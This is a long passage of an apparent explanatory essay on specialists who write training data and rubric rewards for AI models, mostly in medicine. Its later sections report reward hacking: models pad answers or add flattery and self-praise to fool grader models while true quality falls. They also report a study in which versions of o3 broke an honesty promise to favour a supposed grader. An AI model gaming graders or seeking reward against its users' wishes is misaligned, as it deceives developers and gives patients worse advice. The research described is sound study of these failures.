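The mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to help one company on those terms, though nothing in that exchange suggests that they would have written better or worse problems if they had known. Readers of the o3 score had to rely on a verbal promise that the model hadn't trained on the questions. The case also complicates the argument that this work is voluntary, since people can freely agree to a job without knowing a fact that would have changed their minds.

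### Deadlines, monitoring and review

A program called Insightful tracks Mercor contractors' time to the second. It can mark time as unproductive, which Mercor may then deduct from their pay, and it prompts people who haven't typed for a few minutes to say whether they are working. Data companies argue that they need such software to bill accurately and to stop contractors from using a chatbot to do the job. Chatbot use is a real problem because clients are paying for human expertise, and Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had caught some people using AI to assess AI, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

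In at least one case, a shorter deadline clearly changed what a specialist submitted. A retail expert had to invent requests for inventory dashboards that would defeat a model. Her target for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked two chatbots how to make her request impossible for them to answer, and used another to make the result sound more human. The client had ordered an expert's knowledge of where models fail, but what it received was in part chatbot output. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that they struggle constantly to screen out such material. It is unknown how much of it reaches developers or whether it harms their models.

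Deadlines also distort the record of how long the work takes. Chris, who used to write for reality television, switched off the tracker while reading instructions and worked unpaid whenever he ran over. Suppose a task pays $60 an hour and has a target of three and a half hours. A worker who takes five hours but stops the tracker at the target earns $210, or $42 an hour. The log shows the task finished in three and a half hours, so a manager who uses such logs to set the next target will conclude that the last one was reasonable.

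Other effects are plausible, but the interviews don't establish them. When tasks are scarce and arrive without warning, people who can start immediately get most of them. Katya described colleagues jumping on new tasks "like piranhas". A surgeon with a full operating list would miss most of these tasks, so the data may underrepresent people who are busy practising the skill the model is supposed to learn. Workers who expect a project to end soon also have little reason to spend an extra hour on a difficult case, or to point out that the instructions are wrong.

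Review by a second specialist probably has mixed effects. It will catch slips and invented facts, but contractors whose next job depends on approval have a reason to submit what a reviewer will recognise as correct, and to leave out an unusual criterion that needs explaining. This pressure is greater when the people in charge know less about the subject. Lawyers, scientists and designers complained to Dzieza about managers in their twenties who gave contradictory instructions and barely understood the field. One manager responded to a request for guidance with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and told the worker to use their judgement.

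A data company could measure these effects fairly cheaply because it already has the workers and the tasks. It could give the same specialists similar tasks with and without a tight deadline, or with and without a reviewer's approval at stake, and ask independent specialists to compare the results without knowing which was which. A developer could require such a trial in its contract.

### Contractors or employees

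Much of this arrangement depends on the specialists being independent contractors. A company doesn't owe contractors overtime, paid leave, breaks or unemployment benefits, and it can drop them at any time. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work.

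By the time Dzieza's feature appeared, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, accusing it of misclassifying them. They allege that Mercor exerts "extraordinary control" over people it trained for a kind of work that exists only on its platform. According to one suit, a man learned after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and he risked deactivation if he quit the project. Workers had brought similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale AI was settling. These are allegations, and a settlement wouldn't decide whether they are true.

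Mercor's spokeswoman told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can stop whenever a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. The company can also point out that its contractors have no set hours. But the workers' lawyers can cite its detailed instructions, time targets and monitoring, which help it deliver consistent data, as evidence that Mercor controls their work. If the workers win, Mercor might have to pay for the hours that people like Chris now work off the clock, which would also give it a much better idea of how long a good answer takes.

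### Specialists as data collectors

Developers complained about careless or dishonest specialists well before today's market for lawyers and doctors as annotators. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI systems for places with few resources, with specialists who included farmers and radiologists. The developers mostly treated these specialists as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the specialists, calling them lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to improve quality by disciplining them.

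The researchers call this deskilling, because the developers gave people with broad knowledge of a subject a narrow routine and ignored the rest of what they knew. A data collector in the field may notice that a question on the form is wrong, but their job is to fill it in. Because the interviews were with developers, they are better evidence of how developers saw specialists than of why the data was bad. Some specialists may well have been careless, but the retail expert's case suggests how easily the wrong person can be blamed. A manager who looked only at her submission would see a contractor breaking the rules on AI, and might never connect this with the time allowed for the work having been cut by more than half.

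Published research is often vague about who the specialists were. Many of the 112 publications that Díaz and Smith reviewed never explained what made someone an expert. Those that did usually relied on formal education or professional certificates, and seldom on knowledge gained in other ways. Elsewhere, researchers have used "expert" for people with relevant life experience, practised Wikipedia editors, and even a set of reference labels from unidentified annotators.

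The experts mostly contributed what Díaz and Smith call textbook knowledge, meaning separate facts that a person can memorise and repeat. This part of the finding may be out of date, because a team that spends days inventing a mining company's internal documents is using practical knowledge of how such work is done, and people who write criteria for an ideal answer are defining quality in some detail. But the client still decides which professions to imitate, which tasks to order and when it has enough.

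Developers have a good reason to want standardised tasks when thousands of people contribute. Suppose two doctors write rubrics for similar emergencies, and each gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care. One rubric has 8 positive points in total and the other has 40. Developers commonly divide each score by the total, so an answer that omits this advice loses 62.5% of the maximum reward under the first rubric and 12.5% under the second, even though both doctors may think the advice equally important. Someone has to impose a common format, and a developer can't negotiate it with every contributor.

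A developer can involve a few specialists before it hires the rest. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to create datasets and models with experts, and the Google Health teams did some of this with their clinicians. The labellers they hired later all filled in the same form, with questions that someone who knew the disease had helped to write.

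## Specialists' written criteria as a reward

Much of the work that developers now buy from specialists is writing checklists for an ideal reply, which can serve as a reward in training. Developers want these checklists because they extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that has worked very well in mathematics and programming. In those fields a program can check the model's answer, and the result becomes the reward. The method doesn't work for a reply to somebody with chest pain, because a good reply has to be accurate, complete, cautious and clear, and many different replies would do.

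A developer could instead train a reward model on raters' choices between replies. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that this takes many comparisons and that such reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric is a compromise between a reward model and the mathematics check. It describes a good reply in separate statements, each either true or false of a given reply, which a language model can check one at a time. The mathematics check is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

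### From a checklist to a score

A specialist or a language model writes the rubric for each question, and someone sets the points. A grader model then marks several of the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, a project to train models for hospital doctors, use the same scoring rule as *RAR^2* and keep the result between 0 and 1:

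score = (points of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive points), clipped to between 0 and 1

Suppose a rubric gives w points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 4 for explaining the possible causes, 4 for asking about the patient's circumstances, and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the urgent-care and plain-language criteria scores (w + 2) / (w + 10). An answer that meets every criterion except urgent care scores 10 / (w + 10). The first answer scores higher only if w is more than 8.

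| Points for urgent referral (w) | Referral and plain language only | Everything except referral |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Teams that train on rubrics commonly use group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the developer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely. If the group held just the two answers in the table, the adjustment would be the same at w = 9 as at w = 90, because dividing by the spread removes the size of the lead. At w = 7 the adjustment would favour the other answer, even though the referral would still carry more points than anything else on the list. Whoever sets w therefore decides which answer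 wins, even when a doctor has ranked the referral first.

A criterion's points have no effect when all the answers score the same on it. If all 16 answers omit the referral, no value of w will teach the model to add it.

Clipping negative totals to 0 can give a dangerous answer the same reward as a blank one. Suppose the rubric also has a criterion worth −10 for naming a dangerous dose, and an answer names one in plain language but gets nothing else right. Its total is 2 − 10 = −8, so it scores 0, as does a blank answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives credit for each mistake avoided and divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring their signs. With w at 10, the dangerous answer would score 2/30 and the blank one 10/30. This ranks the blank answer higher, but it also gives a third of the maximum score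 for saying nothing.

### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether they could train a model with rubrics without having specialists write each one. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions that already had reference answers, and had OpenAI's models turn each answer into a rubric averaging seven or eight criteria. One rubric, for a man with dangerously acidic blood, gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours and 2 for explaining one of his test results. The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For the version that adds up points, the researchers chose the weights by hand, giving essential criteria 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B,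 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

The medical model's main test was HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by 262 physicians. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the grader's overall mark out of ten. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was up to 7 per cent. Using one generic list for every question, with criteria such as "response is concise", worked less well because the list missed what each question needed.

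In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten instead of adding up points. A language model therefore weighed the criteria case by case, and no person chose a value for w.

To measure the value of specialists' guidance, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, which came with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

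| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, only an overall mark | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, but no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with physicians' rubrics produced no better results than training with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answer, the score fell by almost four points. The researchers conclude that expert guidance is crucial, but these results suggest that it can take the form of a reference answer, which a model then turns into criteria. The size of the drop also depends on which model writes the rubrics. When GPT-4o wrote them without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2 per cent, less than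 a point below the result with physicians' rubrics. Models have improved considerably since GPT-4o, so a reference answer may well add less today.

The weights hardly mattered on average. In another comparison, rubrics with the four importance labels led to a score of 37.2 per cent, and rubrics without them to 38.8 per cent. This fits the Vanguard experiment on search queries, in which the exact share of the expert score made little difference. On most questions, a better answer probably meets more criteria at every level of importance. The weights matter when answers give up one good thing for another, as in the referral example, and an average over 1,000 questions can easily hide the few where the model gave up something vital.

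GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench results, so a model that had learned this grader's tendencies would look better than it was. The gain on the multiple-choice test, which largely avoids this problem, was smaller.

### Rubrics that draw on the patient's future

Nagar and colleagues based their rubrics on what happened to real patients. They took admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, and cut each one at a random point. The model in training is given only the events before the cut. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, is given the whole stay and writes a question that the earlier events should be enough to answer, such as whether to change the dose of an antibiotic. It also writes a reference answer and a rubric, and sets the rubric's points, from −10 to +10.

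The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the rubrics would be based on care that had gone well. This is a sensible precaution, but a patient can recover despite a poor decision, and a rubric based on that case will still reward the decision.

The finished model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It scored 84.9 per cent on new admissions, against 77.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 75.3 per cent for the model it started from. Rubric training alone brought it to 78.0 per cent, and the rest of the gain came from merging its parameters with those of the original model. The comparison with GPT-5 favours the new model, because the same procedure produced the rubrics for training and testing and the same grader applied them. On HealthBench, where physicians had written the criteria, the new model scored 0.415, against 0.364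 for the original.

The trained model's answers were about 8,300 characters long, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5's. Nagar and colleagues think the rubric reward made the model more likely to list every clinical step. The model's largest lead over GPT-5 was in completeness (81 per cent against 60), and it scored slightly lower on communication quality.

Two orthopaedic surgeons then examined the system on spine cases, and two family doctors examined it on cases involving obesity. They compared answers without knowing which model had written them, edited the rubrics for 230 cases, and graded the new model's answers against the edited rubrics. They could reject, rewrite, add or remove criteria and rank them by importance, but they were not asked to set the points. In the referral example, the same ranking could go with points on either side of the threshold. The new model had already finished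 training, so their edits could not change the reward used to train it, although the team used their work to adapt the prompts for the rubric writer and the grader.

The surgeons judged 83 per cent of the criteria relevant and the family doctors 94 per cent. The family doctors rewrote none of them, perhaps because the criteria were good, or perhaps because it is easier to approve a plausible list than to notice what is missing. The grader's verdicts matched the physicians' 77 per cent of the time (kappa 0.42), so the reward was probably wrong fairly often.

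The two pairs of doctors disagreed about the long answers. The surgeons preferred the new model to GPT-5 in 86 per cent of comparisons, and one explained that "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors preferred it in 48 per cent, no better than a tie. They wanted the answer first, and thought ordering every possible test was unwise when resources were limited. The training reward had favoured the surgeons' idea of a good answer, although nobody had decided that it should.

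### Making a little specialist work go further

Physicians' time limits how many rubrics a team can check, so several teams have tried to reuse what physicians have already written. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two replies. Physicians judged each pair of replies three times, and the majority decided which was better. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric that fitted their choice, one physician revised it, and another checked the revision. If the two disagreed, the rubric was revised and checked again. The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173 at $24 an hour, or about $2.16 and less than five and a half minutes of physicians' time per question.

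The team then looked for patterns in the finished rubrics and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. Each principle applies to a type of situation, defined by urgency, uncertainty, the task, and whether the user is a professional. Under one principle, for serious cases that need a physical examination, the model should state the limits of its advice and avoid a definite diagnosis. For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation, retrieves about 23 principles and turns them into criteria for that question. The team generated criteria this way for another 16,872 questions and did not ask physicians to review them.

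They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on each kind of rubric. The table gives its scores on HealthBench and two parts of a Chinese medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
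| Written from the principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Written from the principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On the hard questions, scores rose 16.0 points with the unrevised drafts and 17.7 with physicians' revisions. The revisions made more difference on HealthBench as a whole and on medical reasoning, but the safety score was lower with them. Even the unrevised drafts drew on specialists, because GPT-5.1 wrote them knowing which reply the physicians preferred. The principles did about as well as the revised rubrics on HealthBench, and covering more questions helped on every measure. On these tests, a few minutes of a physician's judgment can evidently improve results considerably.

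Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, went even further in reusing existing work. They work at Optum, the company whose cost-prediction algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They took the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had written for tasks involving health data, such as summarising laboratory results, instead of commissioning new rubrics. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and the researchers tidied the groups by hand and wrote a general criterion for each. For example, rules against inventing patient details and laboratory results both became part of a rule against making up clinical information. The result was 29 criteria, from which a language model picks about 11 or 12 for each conversation.

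Models trained on these criteria did about as well on the physicians' original rubrics as models trained on those rubrics directly, and better than models trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question. The team trained each version only once, so small differences mean little. The smallest model's score fell from 0.345 to 0.051 when the researchers applied all 29 criteria to every conversation instead of only the relevant ones.

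ClinAlign keeps principles from the physicians' work, and a model still has to turn them into specific criteria for each question. The model can add medical detail this way, but it can also get that detail wrong. Health-SCORE keeps 29 criteria and uses them unchanged, so people can check them all in an afternoon. But a rule against making up clinical information doesn't help a grader recognize that a particular drug is dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

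Health-SCORE also weights every criterion equally, adding one point for something good and subtracting one for a mistake. In the referral example, the answer with the referral would then score 2 out of 4 and the answer without it 3 out of 4. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not account for how serious a failure is, and that training could lead a model to neglect clinically important matters that no criterion measures.

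### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A grader model makes mistakes, and training makes them more common because it reinforces any answer that earns credit, even if the credit is undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training small models on medical and scientific rubrics and having three much stronger models grade the same answers against the same criteria.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 83 per cent of the medical criteria. The researchers then used it as the training grader and examined the criteria that the model being trained had only just begun to get credit for. All three stronger models rejected 39 per cent of this new credit early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its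 accuracy on answers from a model trained on its grades.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or accepted answers that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. The most common single mistake was passing an answer that did only one of two required things, although the graders had instructions to fail any answer that missed a part. A specialist who writes "gives the usual dose and the daily maximum" might therefore do better to split it into two criteria.

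Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that a model could get worse while its reward kept rising. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps they had a stronger model from Anthropic grade its answers to a difficult part of HealthBench. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31 per cent after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A developer could avoid this by training with the stronger grader, but it cost 20 times as much, and every answer has to be graded during training.

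The researchers partly blame generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that appear in many rubrics. A model can satisfy that criterion everywhere by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. The researchers' remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always works. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and in science the fall from the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds flattery, self-praise and padding to the ways a model can fool a grader. That study deliberately planted biases in graders to observe how models learn to exploit them during training.

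A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the better grader to those from the original model. The three strong models chose the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of questions when judging with the rubric, but chose the original's on 78 per cent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness, and they were also less accurate and less relevant.

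The likely explanation is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 9 per cent for avoiding something. Listing the facts and warnings an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model can gain points by adding material, and the extra claims include more false ones. HealthBench's physicians struck a somewhat better balance, with 22 per cent of the weight on things to avoid, but the same pattern appeared there. The finding is a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on more balanced rubrics. The judges were also language models, and real doctors don't always prefer brevity, since surgeons liked CLR-voyance's long answers.

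An exact check would not necessarily work better than a rubric. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built simulated medical cases in which a program could score the final decision perfectly. Models trained on that score often raised their average by asking fewer questions before they acted, and then failed on rare dangerous cases. In the diagnostic cases, rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results, though the test included only two high-risk cases. Here too, the reward omitted something a doctor would have wanted, which was to find out enough before deciding.

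### Learning what the grader wants

A model can exploit a grader without representing it, simply by repeating phrases that earned points. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated a more worrying possibility, that training teaches a model to work out what its grader rewards and to do that even when its developers or users want something else. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

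The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts to make it believe that a grader prefers one thing and users or company leaders prefer the opposite. They trained another copy to believe the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is seeking reward.

They applied this to earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. The later version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders valued honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when they had said the opposite. The earlier version did so 40 and 24 per cent of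 the time, respectively. Across 14 programming tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also chose the style the grader rewarded more often than earlier ones did.

These findings all come from programming tasks and one training run, and nobody has repeated them with medical rubrics, but the same incentive exists there. A model trained on physicians' criteria could learn to give good medical advice or to include whatever graders usually give points for, and its rubric scores would look the same either way. The difference would appear in conversations that no grader covers, or when the model had a mistaken idea of what the grader wanted. Asking physicians to judge some answers without a rubric would at least catch cases where earning points and giving good advice had already diverged.

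### A reward that people can read

People can read rubrics, which gives their supporters a good reply to much of this. A reward model's preferences are spread across millions or billions of parameters, so a doctor who suspects that it favours long answers has to run experiments to find out. Anyone who can see a rubric can count how many points it gives for adding material, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Even Yang, Guo and colleagues, who study how models exploit rubrics, say that rubrics make quality "explicit and auditable".

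It is also feasible for physicians to read rubrics in bulk. The medical collection that Gunjal and colleagues released contains about 155,000 criteria. At ten seconds each, physicians could read them all in about 430 hours, less time than ClinAlign's physicians spent on theirs. Reading does lead to changes. In a quarter of ClinAlign's cases, the two physicians did not agree on the first revision and sent the rubric back.

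However, people can dispute a rubric only if they are allowed to see it, and Nagar and colleagues can't publish theirs because of contracts with the hospitals that use the system. A rubric also doesn't show how the grader interprets it. The criterion "Advises urgent care" is clear to a doctor, but only a test will show whether the grader gives credit to an answer that says "see someone if it gets worse".

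The points assigned to each criterion need as much scrutiny as its wording. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its training data with a short rubric about chest pain. The rubric gives 2 points for advising emergency evaluation, 2 for mentioning emergency services, 1 for naming warning signs, and −2 for "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". Under the paper's scoring rule, an answer receives the points for every criterion it meets. Taken literally, an ideal answer scores 3, and the same answer with dangerous advice about medication scores 5. This is only an illustration, and Gunjal and colleagues, whose data it imitates, avoided the problem by adding points for criteria worded this way. But a doctor shown only the wording of the criterion would approve it, and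 could spot the mistake in seconds if shown the points too.

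## When specialists disagree about what a good answer is

If two radiologists disagree about a tumour, a biopsy can show which is right. But suppose someone tells a chatbot they have been thinking about suicide. One psychiatrist may want the reply to give a crisis line immediately, while another worries that such a reply sounds cold and the person will close the chat. Research could measure how many people close it, and the result might change somebody's mind, but it couldn't settle how much a chatbot should try to do for a person in that state, or how much risk is acceptable in trying. Dawid and Skene's method can't help with this part of the disagreement, because it assumes that a true answer exists.

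### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues tested whether psychiatrists agree about replies like these. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how ill the user was and how openly the user described it, and had four language models answer each one. Three US-trained psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model wrote them. They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 on either of the two harm factors means no foreseeable harm.

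| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
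| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every correlation is below 0.40, the usual upper limit for "poor". Averaging the three psychiatrists' marks raises the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

These figures make the psychiatrists sound further apart than they usually were. On a typical answer, their marks were about half a point from their average. For example, marks of 4, 4 and 5 are on average 0.44 points from their mean, and marks of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.67 points from theirs. The correlations are low partly because the answers were so similar. Most marks for harm were near the top of the scale, which left little real variation for the raters to agree about.

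The psychiatrists disagreed more when the stakes were higher. The average distance was 0.60 for answers about suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. The six answers with the widest disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues emphasise these two topics, but the average distance was also 0.60 for answers to people with hallucinations.

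In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because these decide whether a person seeks help. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances. A chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom they can turn to, so C wanted it to remind them that it is an AI and not a professional.

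Few answers included that reminder, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries, including 96 per cent of those that A gave a 4. The rubric describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as having a "clear role statement" and recommending professional care when needed. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the rubric requires, and a narrower question would remove that part. A and C would surely agree on whether an answer says that it comes from an AI, though they would still disagree about whether it should.

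C's standard would have little influence on a model trained to prefer the better of several answers. If C gives all of them a 2, C's marks favour none of them. C gave another mark to only 28 answers, which averaged about 3.6, so C's view would affect training mainly through those.

The paper also misreads C's high marks for harm. Under the rubric, they mean that C saw the least danger of all the raters, but the paper takes them to mean that C saw the most. C apparently thought the answers were mostly harmless but still inadequate, which is a coherent position but not the uniformly strict one that the paper describes.

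The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had reasons for their marks, but weaker evidence that those reasons explain most of the differences between them. The psychiatrists explained their marks only afterwards, and each rated every answer once, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been a month later. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response", and they worry that long discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgment. That worry is reasonable but untested, and the retina specialists at Google learned only through discussion that some of their disagreements were about definitions.

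### What three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues rightly call their result an existence proof. It shows that three qualified psychiatrists, with a shared rubric and some practice, can disagree substantially about the same answers, but not how often psychiatrists do so. Having A, B and C rate another 1,000 answers would make their figures more precise, but finding out how typical they are would require more psychiatrists. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it's also impossible to tell whether their differences reflect schools of thought or personal habits.

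Other groups of experts have agreed much better. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses, prescriptions and advice. The intraclass correlation for their average rating ranged from 0.748 to 0.940, equivalent to about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single rater. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who judged whether answers were correct had an average kappa of 0.61. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47.

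Experts sometimes agree about emotional support too, but how much they agree seems to depend heavily on the exact question. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated 60 supportive replies and agreed well on how soothing they were (kappa 0.80), but much less on how endorsing they were (0.40).

### Sixty thousand verdicts

HealthBench provides a much larger set of judgments. For this benchmark, OpenAI also asked physicians whether particular answers met particular criteria, so that it could compare their verdicts with a grader model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a single answer judged against one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

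This agreement is weaker than it looks, because physicians said "met" 77 per cent of the time and so would differ on only 35 per cent of cases by chance alone. Pairs of physicians differed on about 22 per cent, so their agreement corrected for chance is 1 − 0.22 / 0.354, or about 0.38.

Borgohain and Mariathas then measured how much of the variation in the verdicts came from each source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 per cent, the criterion's identity for 15.8 per cent, and the individual case for the remaining 81.8 per cent. Few physicians were much more lenient than the rest. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

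The 81.8 per cent includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers that both physicians recognised, as when both passed a good answer and both failed a bad one. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variation within cases is half the rate at which pairs differ, or 0.11, while the total variation is 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 61 per cent of the total, and the remaining part of the 81.8, a little over 20 points, comes from differences between answers on which physicians agreed.

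For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded the kind of uncertainty involved, so Borgohain and Mariathas could check whether disagreement came from gaps in the conversation or in medical knowledge.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

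Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical ambiguity made almost no difference. Two physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can still agree that a good answer should say so. But if the user hasn't mentioned their age or other medicines, the physicians may make different assumptions about them.

Missing context has a clear effect on disagreement but explains only about 3 per cent of the variation, and nobody has tested whether physicians agree once the missing details are added. Much of the rest may arise because the same physician judges the same case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. This kind of inconsistency can't be measured in HealthBench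 because no physician judged the same case twice.

### How far the two studies conflict

The identity of the rater mattered a great deal among the psychiatrists and hardly at all in HealthBench. The HealthBench figure of 2.4 per cent measures only how lenient each physician was overall, which explains much of the difference. Psychiatrist C was the harshest on boundaries and the most generous on harm, and those two habits partly cancel out in an overall average. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a personal standard for each criterion, these standards accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8 per cent of all the variation, which is still a small share.

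The HealthBench physicians also had a narrower task than the psychiatrists, who decided for themselves what good boundaries were. The physicians judged only whether an answer met a criterion that someone had already chosen. A physician who believes that every health answer should include a reminder about AI can't fail an answer for lacking one unless a criterion requires one. The choice of criteria therefore removed some disagreements about values before the physicians began rating.

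The result on medical ambiguity concerns questions to which medicine has no firm answer, such as which of two treatments works better. A and C disagreed about something else, what a chatbot should do for its users, so the result also doesn't show that values are unimportant.

The two studies support each other on missing context. B told Jafari and colleagues that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the answer, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Some messages were very vague. One user with a drinking problem wrote, "My after-work routine has gotten a bit more... elaborate these days." A psychiatrist who pictures a tired office worker will want a different reply from one who pictures somebody close to losing their job and family.

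How much of the disagreement is principled is still disputed. If differences in clinical outlook explained most of it, a physician's past judgments of a criterion would help predict their next one. In HealthBench, they helped only a little. Outlook may matter more for broad questions about mental health, but testing this would take many more than three psychiatrists.

### Asking what the chatbot did

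Raters might agree more if developers asked them about observable behaviour instead of quality. The American mental-health company Spring Health has tried this with VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. A language model plays the user, and clinicians or another language model rate the conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot guides the user to human care.

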